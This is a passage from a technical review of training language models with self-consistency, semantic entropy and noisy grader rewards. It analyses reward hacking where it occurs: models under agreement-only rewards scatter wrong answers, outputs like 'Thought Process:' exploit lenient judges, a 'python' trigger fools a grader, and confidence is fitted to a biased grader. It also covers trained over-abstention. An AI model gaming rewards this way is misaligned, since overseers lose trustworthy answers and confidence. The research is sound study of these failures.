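Liao and colleagues add evidence from outside the model by having a second model write a short Python program to recompute each rollout's answer. If the results match, the rollout gets five votes instead of one. In the example with 11 votes for A and 9 for B, a single confirmed B rollout would give B 13 votes and the win. A single mistaken confirmation can do as much harm in a close vote, which is a concern because the checks were right only about 73% of the time.

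With the checks, accuracy was still higher than with plain voting in all 15 combinations of five models and three test sets, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. Most of this gain disappeared when the model wrote its own checks (16.7%), but two other models kept most of their gains when they did the same.

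A checker that is too weak gives worse results than plain voting. A checker with 0.5 billion parameters often copied the rollout's answer into its program and printed it, so it confirmed the answer whether or not it was correct. A small Qwen model trained with this checker averaged 14.3%, compared with 15.7% when trained with plain voting.

The largest gain came on logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers. Majority voting lowered a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while checks with a logic solver raised it to 78.5%. A solver that can settle these puzzles is nearly an answer key, so the result is better evidence about the value of correct rewards than about training without them.

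### When exploration prevents collapse

Trainers can also add a term that keeps the probability spread over several answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how strong such a term must be. In their simplest case, the model answers one question with n possible answers, each answer earns a reward equal to its share, and a term with strength c pulls all n probabilities towards equality. There are three regimes:

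- Below c = 1/n, the model almost always commits to the answer that was most probable at the start.
- Above c = n/(4(n − 1)), all answers end up equally probable.
- Between the two values, either can happen, depending on the starting probabilities.

With ten possible answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. Neither outcome would help in a case like A and B, since the model either commits to the wrong answer or loses its information about which answers are likely. Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration that treats all answers alike never changes their order, so it cannot correct a wrong majority. Raising the sampling temperature changes how fast collapse happens but does not prevent it.

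A bonus for rare answers is more practical. Suppose an answer with share s gets a bonus of c × ln(1/s), and one rollout in a group of 32 disagrees with the rest. The dissenter earns c × ln 32, and each of the others earns 1 + c × ln(32/31). The dissenter earns more if c is above 1/ln 31, or about 0.29. Hwang and Hwang give the general threshold as 1/ln(G − 1) for a group of G rollouts. If the trainer adds the bonus after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, c must be about two to three times larger.

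In tests on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with MATH-500, adding the bonus before the division prevented collapse and kept more correct answers among the samples. The model solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts, but its single answers were less accurate than with plain majority voting. The bonus is therefore useful mainly when a tool check or another method can pick out the correct answer afterwards.

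### Errors that no longer vary

Semantic entropy can't detect errors that a model makes consistently, and training on agreement makes varying errors consistent. In the example, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0, so a detector based on disagreement would probably flag the question before training but not after.

The experiments measured the rise in agreement, the frequency of wrong majorities and the collapse to a single answer. They did not test a consistency-based detector on the trained models, so the claim that training makes such detectors fail is an inference. It must be true for a model that always answers "1", because entropy is then zero on every question and the AUROC is 0.5. The effect on a partly trained model is uncertain, and detection might even improve for a time if correct answers become uniform sooner than wrong ones.

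A developer can easily notice some failures without an answer key by checking whether different questions get the same answer, whether the reward suddenly jumps, or whether the final answer contradicts the reasoning. These checks would miss a model that gives each question its own plausible wrong answer. A copy of the model from before training would still split 55 to 45 between A and B, so running the detector on that copy should preserve the warning, though this too is untested. Stated confidence won't reveal the error if training has taught it to follow consistency, as a later section discusses. The next section covers a reward that instead scatters the wrong answers.

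## Training with semantic entropy: abstention labels and the CSR reward

Researchers have used semantic entropy in training in two ways. A method from 2024 measures the spread of a model's answers once, before training, to decide which questions the model should decline. Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), from 2026, changes the spread by rewarding the model when its right answers agree with one another and when its wrong answers disagree.

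### Abstention labels from ten samples

Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, trained Llama 3 8B on labels that come from the model's own answers. They prepared each question in four steps:

1. The model answers once with little randomness, which gives its standard answer.
2. It answers ten more times with more randomness, and another language model groups these ten answers by meaning.
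3. If the semantic entropy of the groups is above a threshold, the training label is "I don't know the answer".
4. Otherwise the label is the model's standard answer, whether right or wrong.

The earlier example of ten answers about the capital of Australia has an entropy of 0.90. With a threshold of 0.75, the model would learn to decline that question, and with a threshold of 1 it would learn to repeat its standard answer. Tjandra and colleagues tried nine thresholds from 0.25 to 2.25 and kept the one that worked best on held-out questions with known answers, so choosing the threshold requires an answer key even though creating the labels doesn't.

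To compare methods, they introduced the accuracy-engagement distance (AED). If a model answers C of N questions correctly and I incorrectly,

AED = √((I² + (N − C)²) / (2N²))

The AED is 0 for a model that answers everything correctly and 1 for one that answers everything wrongly. On a set of 2,500 questions, a model that answers all of them and gets 70% right has an AED of 0.30, while a model that answers only ten and gets seven right has an AED of 0.71, although both are equally accurate on the questions they answer.

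The AED penalizes guessing fairly lightly. If a model answers a fraction i of the questions wrong and declines to answer a fraction u, the formula implies that answering one more question improves the AED whenever the chance of being right is above i/(2i + u). For a model that gets 10% wrong and declines 40%, that threshold is about 17%.

The table gives the average AED for answers in full sentences (long) and in a few words (short). R-Tuning, an earlier method, labels a question "I don't know" if the model got it wrong. R-Tuning-U uses the entropy over exact wordings.

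| Training | Long | Short | Long, new datasets | Short, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.380 | 0.467 | 0.425 | 0.525 |
| R-Tuning | 0.399 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.508 |
| R-Tuning-U | 0.521 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.485 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.364 | 0.428 | 0.406 | 0.473 |

Tjandra and colleagues report that their method reduces hallucination rates by up to 30.1% for long answers and 8.7% for short ones. These figures are reductions in AED, which also depends on how many questions the model declines, and each is measured against the weaker of the two earlier methods. Compared with the model without this training, AED fell by 4% for long answers and 8% for short ones.

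The 30.1% is also relative to a baseline that doesn't suit long answers. Ten differently worded sentences have an entropy over wordings of 2.30, which is above every threshold tried. R-Tuning-U would therefore teach the model to decline a question even if all ten sentences gave the same fact. Semantic entropy avoids this only if the answers are grouped well by meaning. When a smaller model grouped them, the AED for long answers was 0.411, worse than without training.

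### Errors that count as knowledge

A model that wrongly answers "Sydney" all ten times has an entropy of zero, so its training label is "Sydney". Fine-tuning then makes the error more likely, as a majority-vote reward would, although here the labels stay fixed. If only nine of the ten answers are "Sydney", the entropy is 0.33, and the label is still "Sydney" at eight of the nine thresholds.

Errors of this kind are common and don't seem to be rarer in larger models. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted the wrong answers that models repeated in all of 15 further samples. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. For Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy distinguished varying errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.88,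 but the AUROC for repeated errors was 0.46, slightly worse than chance, as expected for errors that never vary.

Checking answers against a second model can help catch errors that the first model makes consistently. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error consistently, the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did the same in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues used this check to improve an error detector, but it could also remove some bad labels before training.

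Written reasoning may make entropy labels less reliable. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning with the same parameters. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The models also made fewer errors overall with reasoning on. The share of questions on which fewer than half of eight samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average, so a reasoning model may still produce fewer wrong labels in total.

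### Over-abstention on new questions

An and Xu (2025) retested the entropy labels on Llama 3 8B in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*. They trained the model on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, and tested it on three other datasets as well. The table shows the share of all questions that the model answered correctly.

| Training | Pararel | TriviaQA | NaturalQuestions | SciQ |
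|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 68.4% | 37.1% | 65.3% |
| R-Tuning | 40.5% | 26.3% | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| Entropy labels, supervised | 45.9% | 24.0% | 9.4% | 9.2% |
| Entropy labels, GRPO | 35.1% | 47.3% | 13.0% | 46.4% |
| FISCORE | 59.4% | 61.7% | 21.7% | 52.4% |

The model with supervised entropy labels kept most of its correct answers on Pararel but lost about two-thirds of them on TriviaQA and six-sevenths on SciQ, mainly because it declined to answer too often. R-Tuning, whose labels depend on the true answers, did nearly as badly. Reinforcement learning with the entropy labels did much better on TriviaQA and SciQ. The losses therefore seem to come mainly from supervised fine-tuning on a narrow set of questions, rather than from entropy as a measure. The experiment doesn't show how much the training strengthened repeated errors.

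FISCORE, An and Xu's method, judges each answer separately instead of giving one label to the question. The model writes an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as an abstention. In a group of ten rollouts, "sure" earns a reward of 1 if at least five rollouts give answers with the same meaning as that answer, and "unsure" earns 1 if fewer do. A separate reward for correct answers keeps the model from earning the confidence reward by giving the same wrong answer every time.

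### The CSR reward

FISCORE rewards a statement about agreement, whereas CSR rewards the agreement itself. Yu and colleagues give each rollout a correctness reward plus a term for how well its agreement with the others matches its correctness. If g is the share of the other rollouts in the group that have the same meaning, the reward is

1 + λ × g if the answer is correct
λ × (1 − g) if the answer is wrong

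The weight λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. The user samples several answers and computes a confidence from their semantic entropy, since the model doesn't state one.

Suppose a group of eight has three answers for Canberra, four for Sydney and one for Melbourne, and λ is 1.

| Answer | Rollouts | g | Reward | Advantage | Advantage, correctness-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | 0.29 | 1.29 | +1.18 | +1.29 |
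| Sydney | 4 | 0.43 | 0.57 | −0.96 | −0.77 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.32 | −0.77 |

Training makes Canberra more likely and Sydney less likely, as a correctness-only reward would. It also makes Melbourne more likely, although Melbourne is wrong.

When every answer in a group is wrong, CSR usually still gives a training signal, while a correctness-only reward gives none. If seven rollouts answer Sydney and one answers Melbourne, Melbourne gets an advantage of +2.65, regardless of λ. But if all eight answer Sydney, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing. CSR therefore doesn't directly correct the errors the model repeats most consistently, which entropy labels would reinforce.

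### Agreement without correctness

Yu and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA with only the agreement term. Accuracy fell from 19% to about 3% within the first 2,000 questions. To explain this, they split the group's average agreement reward into two parts:

average = α × (average g of correct rollouts) + (1 − α) × (1 − average g of wrong rollouts)

Here α is the share of correct rollouts. When α is small, nearly all the reward comes from the second part, which is highest when the wrong answers all differ. Suppose two of eight rollouts are right and the other six each give a different wrong answer. Each right rollout agrees with one of the seven others, so its reward is 1/7, or about 0.14. Each wrong rollout's reward is 1, and the average is 0.79. If the model replaced the two right answers with two new wrong answers, the average would be 1.

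This is confidence reward hacking, even though the model never states a confidence. The AUROC was of little use for detecting it, since it ranged between 0.84 and 0.99 on the few questions the model still got right. An and Xu saw the same failure when they set the weight of FISCORE's correctness reward to zero. Their model earned rewards for wrong answers marked "unsure" and abstained on almost every question.

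Adding the correctness reward only partly solves the problem. If one rollout is right and the other seven give different wrong answers, the right one earns 1 and each of the others earns λ. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the right answer's advantage flips from +2.65 to −2.65 as soon as λ passes 1, halfway through training. At λ = 1.2, even when two rollouts are right and the other six give different wrong answers, each right one earns 1.17 and each wrong one earns 1.20.

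Yu and colleagues start λ below 1 for this reason and raise it as correct answers become more common. But on HotpotQA, Llama's accuracy was still only 27% at the end of training.

### Results on three model families

The table compares CSR with the untrained models and with correctness-only training. Training used 10,000 HotpotQA questions without supporting text. Accuracy and the first ECE and AUROC columns are for HotpotQA, and the last two columns average HotpotQA with three datasets not used in training.

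| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, four datasets | AUROC, four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.8% | 0.295 | 0.71 | 0.173 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Correctness-only | 30.8% | 0.257 | 0.81 | 0.186 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CSR | 27.0% | 0.098 | 0.91 | 0.108 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 23.6% | 0.305 | 0.84 | 0.259 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correctness-only | 25.5% | 0.301 | 0.84 | 0.258 | 0.78 |
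| Qwen 2.5 7B | CSR | 24.4% | 0.115 | 0.93 | 0.111 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 24.6% | 0.256 | 0.77 | 0.201 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | Correctness-only | 30.7% | 0.253 | 0.79 | 0.206 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | CSR | 29.8% | 0.097 | 0.87 | 0.130 | 0.80 |

On HotpotQA, models trained with CSR were 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points less accurate than models trained only on correctness. Averaged over the four datasets, CSR lowered accuracy by 1.8 points with Llama and 1.0 with Qwen, but did not lower it with Mistral. The drop in accuracy depends on λ. With Qwen3-14B, the original λ values reduced accuracy, so Yu and colleagues lowered the range to 0.5–0.7. A team that uses CSR on a new model may have to tune λ again.

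CSR helped much less when the questions came with passages that contained the answer. On HotpotQA with passages, Qwen's ECE was already 0.075 before training. It fell to 0.071 with correctness-only training and to 0.059 with CSR.

The method also raises AUROC almost automatically. A question counts as correct if at least half of its 16 sampled answers are right, and those right answers necessarily agree with each other, so scattering the wrong answers on other questions raises the score. The score is fair to the models in the table, but it measures how well agreement identifies questions the model usually gets right, which is easier than judging a single answer.

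To check that the gains did not depend on semantic entropy, Yu and colleagues applied four other measures of confidence to the same sampled answers. One, like semantic entropy, uses the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. The other three compare answers by shared words instead of meaning, and two of them have parameters that must be fitted on questions with known answers. CSR had better average ECE and AUROC than both alternatives in 23 of 24 comparisons.

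All four measures still depend on how similar the answers are, which is the training target, so they don't test whether the spread reflects anything else. In the one exception, which used the most flexible fitted measure, the untrained Llama model had an average ECE of 0.029, slightly better than CSR's 0.031. A developer with enough known answers can therefore get good calibration from Llama without retraining it. CSR still had the higher AUROC in that comparison, 0.79 against 0.75, so its more distinctive benefit is separating right answers from wrong ones.

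### Whether scattered errors are honest uncertainty

One test question was who said that one man's vulgarity is another's lyric. The correct answer is Justice Harlan, and no version of Llama got it right in 16 attempts. The untrained model answered George Carlin ten times, and its 16 answers together gave a confidence of 0.35. After correctness-only training, it answered George Carlin all 16 times, with a confidence of 1. After training with CSR, it answered George Carlin five times and named ten other people, and its confidence was 0.11.

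A user who samples several answers is clearly better off with the CSR model, because the spread of the answers is a useful warning of error. This warning also worked better than before on datasets outside the training data. The model can't coordinate its rollouts, because it generates each one without access to the others. If its answers vary mainly on questions it would have gotten wrong, even new ones, something in the model must track how likely it is to be right. On this view, the spread encodes what the model knows about its own accuracy, much as a stated confidence does.

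CSR's gain may come mostly from flattening the model's probabilities. Answers with a probability near 100% would still agree across samples, while less probable ones would vary more, without any new self-knowledge. Yu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes answers agree more than sampling from the model's unadjusted probabilities would. Sampling the model without CSR training at higher temperatures would show how much of the gain flattening can explain.

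The main objection is that the spread no longer shows what the model believed before training. Eight of the ten other names in the CSR model's answers did not appear among the untrained model's 16 answers. Training rewards such names for being different, whether or not the model finds them plausible. (One of them, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, was at least a judge.)

The spread of a model's answers was also an unreliable record of its uncertainty before CSR. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that models trained only to predict text often have a calibrated spread. When such a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, that answer is right about 70% of the time. They argue that this is a by-product of learning to predict text. If the answer were right only 60% of the time, the model could predict text better by giving it less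 often, and training tends to make such easy improvements. Both reinforcement learning for chat and having the model write out its reasoning disrupt this calibration. Yu and colleagues started from chat models, so CSR may partly repair earlier damage.

The CSR formula does not aim for the same balance, however. Suppose a model's favourite answer is right with probability p, and the model gives it in a share s of rollouts and a different wrong answer in each of the others. With λ = 1 and no division by the standard deviation, the average reward is

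1 + s² × (2p − 1)

This is highest at s = 1 if p is above 0.5 and at s = 0 if p is below 0.5. To maximize it, a model that is 70% sure should always give the same answer, and one that is 30% sure should never give its best guess. Agreement that matches p is optimal only when p is 0 or 1. The low ECE in the experiments therefore doesn't come from reaching the reward's optimum, and much longer training could make calibration worse. Comparing the CSR model's spread with that of the same model before chat training would show whether CSR restores the original balance or replaces it.

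CSR also discourages the model from abstaining. If all eight rollouts are "I don't know", they are consistent but count as wrong, so each earns 0, while eight different wrong guesses earn λ each. On HotpotQA, the untrained Llama model refused to answer in 12.6% of its samples. Correctness-only training lowered this to 5.3%, and CSR lowered it to 0.1%. The uncertainty shows only when a user asks the same question many times, so a user who reads one answer sees a guess with no sign of doubt.

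## Grader errors and label noise in confidence training

CSR, RLCR, Rewarding Doubt and the threshold penalties all rely on a grader to decide which answers are correct, and graders make mistakes. A string match may reject "0.5" because the answer key contains "1/2", and a model judge may accept a fluent wrong answer. A confidence reward therefore pushes q towards the probability that the grader accepts an answer, which can differ from p, the probability that the answer is right.

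### The best confidence under fixed error rates

Let a now stand for the false-accept rate, the probability that the grader accepts a wrong answer, and b for the false-reject rate, the probability that it rejects a right one. In the simplest case, both rates are the same for every answer. The grader's chance of accepting an answer with success probability p is then

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

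Under a proper scoring rule, the best confidence to state is now this chance instead of p:

q = a + (1 − a − b)p

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, this gives the following values.

| p | Best q |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.305 |
| 0.50 | 0.475 |
| 0.90 | 0.815 |
| 1 | 0.90 |

A fully trained model would never state less than 5% or more than 90%. It would slightly overstate its confidence when p is below a third and understate it when p is higher.

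The distortion is modest at these rates. The imaginary model that is right on 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones would state confidences of 81.5% and 30.5%, giving an ECE of 0.045 when measured against true accuracy. Its AUROC would stay at 0.81 because q still rises with p. Under RLCR, it would still do best by giving its most probable answer. That changes only if a + b exceeds 1, because wrong answers then pass more often than right ones.

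### Thresholds that no honest answer can reach

Suppose people show an answer only if its stated confidence is at least t. The model's success probability then has to be at least

p = (t − a)/(1 − a − b)

The table compares the grader above with a more lenient one, whose error rates come from a real model judge.

| Threshold t | p needed with a = 0.05, b = 0.10 | p needed with a = 0.336, b = 0.162 |
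|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 1 | never reached |

At a threshold of 0.9, a model trained with the stricter grader should answer only when it is certain. A model trained with the lenient grader would never answer at 0.9, but at 0.3 it would answer every question, including those it is sure to get wrong.

Putting the threshold into the reward has the same effect. With a threshold of 0.9, a rejected answer loses 9 points. An answer that is 99% likely to be right would earn 0.90 points on average under a perfect grader. The stricter grader accepts it only 89.2% of the time, so it loses 0.085 points on average and the model should abstain. This caution would look like poor self-knowledge, although the grader causes it.

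### How often graders are wrong

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grader errors in reinforcement learning. Rule-based checkers that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers, while model judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones, though both groups have exceptions.

The MATH-500 error rates in the table below come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), as Gupta and Joshi report them. The other two pairs come from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025). The last two columns use the formula for the best q.

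| Grader and questions | a | b | Best q for p = 0.3 | Best q for p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0 | 0.104 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Language model as judge, MATH-500 | 0.336 | 0.162 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| AceMath-7B-RM (reward model), GSM8K | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| RM-Mistral-7B (reward model), programming | 0.53 | 0.233 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

With RM-Mistral-7B, an answer with a 30% chance of being right and one with a 90% chance would get confidences only 14 points apart. The measured false-accept rates of both reward models may be too low, because El Mansouri and colleagues made the wrong answers by altering right ones, for example by changing numbers, and a model's natural mistakes may be more convincing.

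Many right answers are rejected because of their notation. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. In another, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that had been rewritten in a mathematically identical form to the key. Rule-based checkers reject 7% to 14% of right answers in mathematics but 42% to 65% on general science questions. A model trained with such a science checker should state at most 35% to 58% confidence, even when it is certain.

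The answer key may also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of graded mathematical reasoning steps. An outdated key causes similar errors. If it names a former office-holder, the grader always rejects the current name and accepts the old one.

A grader's error rates can depend on question difficulty. One judge that worked without an answer key rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest. If this judge made no other errors, the model from the easy-and-hard example would maximize its reward by stating 89% confidence on the easy questions and only 15% on the hard ones, where it is right 30% of the time. Error rates can also change during training. The same kind of judge accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model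 and 83% from a strong one, so the confidence that earns the most reward could rise during training without any gain in accuracy.

### When a misconception passes more often than the truth

If the grader's error rates depend only on whether an answer is right, the errors compress the confidence scale but don't change which answer is best. Errors that depend on the answer itself can also change which answer is best.

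A hypothetical model judge has no answer key and is partly biased toward the common mistake that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It marks "Sydney" correct 90% of the time and "Canberra" correct 60% of the time. The table gives the average RLCR reward for three responses.

| Response | Accepted | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra, 100% confidence | 60% | 0.20 |
| Canberra, 60% confidence | 60% | 0.36 |
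| Sydney, 90% confidence | 90% | 0.81 |

A model that knows Australia's capital gets the highest reward by answering "Sydney" with high confidence. A correctness-only reward would also favour "Sydney", but it would not train the model to state 90% confidence. Rewarding Doubt does not train the answer, so the model could keep answering "Canberra", but it would learn to lower its confidence to 60%.

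Suppose that one question in ten is of this kind, and that on the rest the grader makes no mistakes and the model is right 90% of the time. The model states 90% confidence on every question and the grader accepts 90% of its answers, so its ECE measured against the grader's verdicts is 0. Its true accuracy is 81%, so its true ECE is 0.09. The model has become calibrated to the grader, and its stated confidence does not distinguish the misconceptions from its other answers.

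Tan and colleagues' proof that averaging over thresholds never rewards deliberate mistakes does not cover grader errors, because it assumes that each question has a well-defined set of correct answers and that the evaluator recognizes them. If the grader is flawed, a reward of this kind, such as RLCR's, still gives the model no reason to seek answers that the grader will reject, but it may give the model a reason to prefer a wrong answer that the grader accepts.

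A grader can accept responses that contain no answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3-70B, used as a judge, accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases 80.6% of the time on average. Under RLCR, such a response with a stated confidence of 80.6% would earn 0.65 on average, more than a serious attempt with a lower chance of acceptance. In one experiment with an ordinary correctness reward, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". People would notice that quickly, but a confident misconception is harder to notice because it looks like any other answer.

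A model learns to exploit a flaw in the grader only if it produces the text that triggers the flaw often enough and the grader reliably rewards that text. In a controlled test on arithmetic, training with a grader that also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

Using several judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that, for this reason, nine frontier models used as judges were worth only about two independent votes. If all nine share the belief about Sydney, a majority vote makes the wrong verdict more certain.

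### How much noise accuracy can withstand

Most experiments with imperfect graders measure accuracy and do not ask the model for a confidence. Their results can look reassuring because a noisy reward can still favour right answers on average. When errors depend only on correctness, the average reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by 1 − a − b, where a and b are the grader's two error rates. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, finds that noise slows learning when this difference is positive and reverses it when the difference is negative.

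El Mansouri and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K and randomly flipped the grader's verdicts at known rates. The last column gives the range of confidences that a proper scoring rule would reward with the same grader.

| a | b | Accuracy | Range of best q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 74.3% | 0 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 69.4% | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 65.9% | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 62.2% | 0.3 to 0.6 |
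| 0.4 | 0.5 | 48.4% | 0.4 to 0.5 |

When the grader accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 40% of correct ones, accuracy was 12 points lower than without grading errors, but confidence fully trained on those grades would span only 30 percentage points.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found smaller losses in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and inverted every test result in a random share of the rollout groups. With 20% of groups inverted, the average score on new problems stayed within one percentage point of the score without noise, although the 95% confidence interval extends to a loss of 2.9 points. Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so at this noise level the average advantage keeps its direction but shrinks to 60% of its noise-free size.

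That explanation does not apply to stated confidence. If a confidence reward used the same inverted results, a model that was 90% sure of its answer would maximize its expected reward by stating 74%, and a model that was certain would do so by stating 80%. A grader accurate enough for training answers can therefore be too noisy for training confidence.

The kind of error mattered as well as the rate. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of individual rollouts instead of whole groups, the final score was 0.863, compared with 0.884 without noise. When they replaced the programming tests with model judges, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 with real tests. Both judge results come from single runs.

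Rahman and colleagues used a harsher kind of noise, replacing the correct answer with the model's own most frequent wrong answer on a fixed share of training questions. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted. Llama models got worse at 50% corruption and above, as did a Qwen model on graph problems. On mathematics, Llama's training reward was nearly the same at every level of corruption, which suggests that it memorized wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

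With 70% of labels corrupted, a model that couldn't tell which labels were wrong would get more reward for its usual mistake than for the right answer. So Qwen's tolerance of label noise can't come from learning the strategy that maximizes reward. Perhaps correct methods carry over between problems more than mistakes do. A confidence reward would still score each right answer against the corrupted labels, and only about 30% of right answers would be marked correct.

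*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a label influences training only if the model can produce an answer that matches it, so a wrong label that the model can't match doesn't do this kind of harm. If the answer key contains an absurd answer that the model never gives, every rollout is marked wrong and a correctness-only reward provides no training signal. A Brier reward would still train the model to state 0% confidence on that question.

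Other results are less reassuring about accuracy. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also used a model's own wrong answers as labels. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points across five mathematics benchmarks with 10% wrong labels, and by 9.8 points with all labels wrong. On checking, 16.4% of those "wrong" labels turned out to be correct, because the original key was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent answer. Experiments that appear to show models learning from entirely wrong labels may therefore have used many correct ones.

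More compute does not simply remove the damage from label noise. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* increased the number of rollouts per question for two small Qwen models on GSM8K, and the accuracy gap persisted.

### A direct measurement of calibration under noise

The closest evidence on calibration comes from supervised training. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained Laya, a classifier that assigns a probability to each of several named options, such as the departments that could handle a customer's message. They corrupted some of the 2,818 training labels and left the 1,065 test labels unchanged.

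| Corrupted training labels | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | +6.6 points | 0.070 |
| 10%, random option | 86.7% | −4.6 points | 0.064 |
| 20%, random option | 83.5% | −12.3 points | 0.131 |
| 40%, random option | 78.1% | −24.3 points | 0.244 |
| 20%, most confusable option | 79.4% | −7.2 points | 0.089 |

With 10% random errors, accuracy hardly changed and ECE improved slightly, but the model went from overconfident to underconfident. ECE didn't reveal this shift because it measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, not which of the two is higher.

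The effect is roughly as large as the formula predicts. At 40% noise, the formula gives an average confidence between 48% and 51% for questions with 3 to 12 options, and the measured average was 54%. This supports the formula only approximately, because Khan and Misri ran each noise level once. The training procedure also included a final adjustment of the probabilities, which was fitted to labels with the same errors.

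In the last row, all the corrupted labels for a given class were set to the same wrong option, the one the model was already most likely to choose. Accuracy fell more than twice as much as it did with random errors at the same rate, but ECE was lower (0.089 versus 0.131). A team that compared the two models by ECE alone would choose the less accurate one.

### How noisy test labels hide the problem

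Khan and Misri could see the shift because their test labels lacked the added errors. If a team tests a model with the same grader that was used to train it, the shift is hidden because the model's stated confidence and its measured accuracy are off by the same amount. In the example with a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, the trained model states 81.5% on easy questions, the grader accepts 81.5% of its answers, and the measured ECE is 0. An honest model that states 90% on easy questions gets a measured ECE of 0.045 over the easy and hard questions together, so the test ranks it below the distorted model.

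Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, observed this reversal when they adjusted the probabilities of already trained classifiers. In a task of telling pictures of animals from pictures of vehicles, fitting the probabilities to the average of three human labels lowered the ECE measured on such labels from 0.028 to 0.005, but worsened calibration against the dataset's original labels. On census income data with simulated label errors, the true ECE was 0.066 before adjustment, 0.092 after fitting to the noisy labels and 0.008 after correcting for the errors.

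Label errors also distort AUROC. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors unrelated to confidence pull the score towards 0.5. In the easy-and-hard example, a true AUROC of 0.81 would appear as 0.76. Errors that correlate with confidence can push the score either way. Some graders based on shared wording favour short answers, and so do some confidence measures. In the paper's tests, answer length alone looked competitive as a confidence measure under such graders, but it came last under a model judge.

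Weak graders can underrate a good confidence measure as well as overrate a bad one. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) ranked seven measures using human judgements and then automatic graders. For Qwen 2.5 7B on TriviaQA, agreement between an answer and other samples ranked first by human judgement but sixth on average under graders of medium quality. Of the 67 papers on uncertainty in language models that they surveyed, 61 used automatic grading, and only 14 of those checked the grader against people.

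### Correcting the reward

If a and b are known, a trainer can undo their effect on average. Let v be the grader's verdict, 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The corrected verdict is

u = (v − a)/(1 − a − b)

The corrected label averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. For example, if the grader accepts wrong answers at a rate of a = 0.05 and rejects right answers at a rate of b = 0.10, an acceptance counts as 1.12 and a rejection as −0.06.

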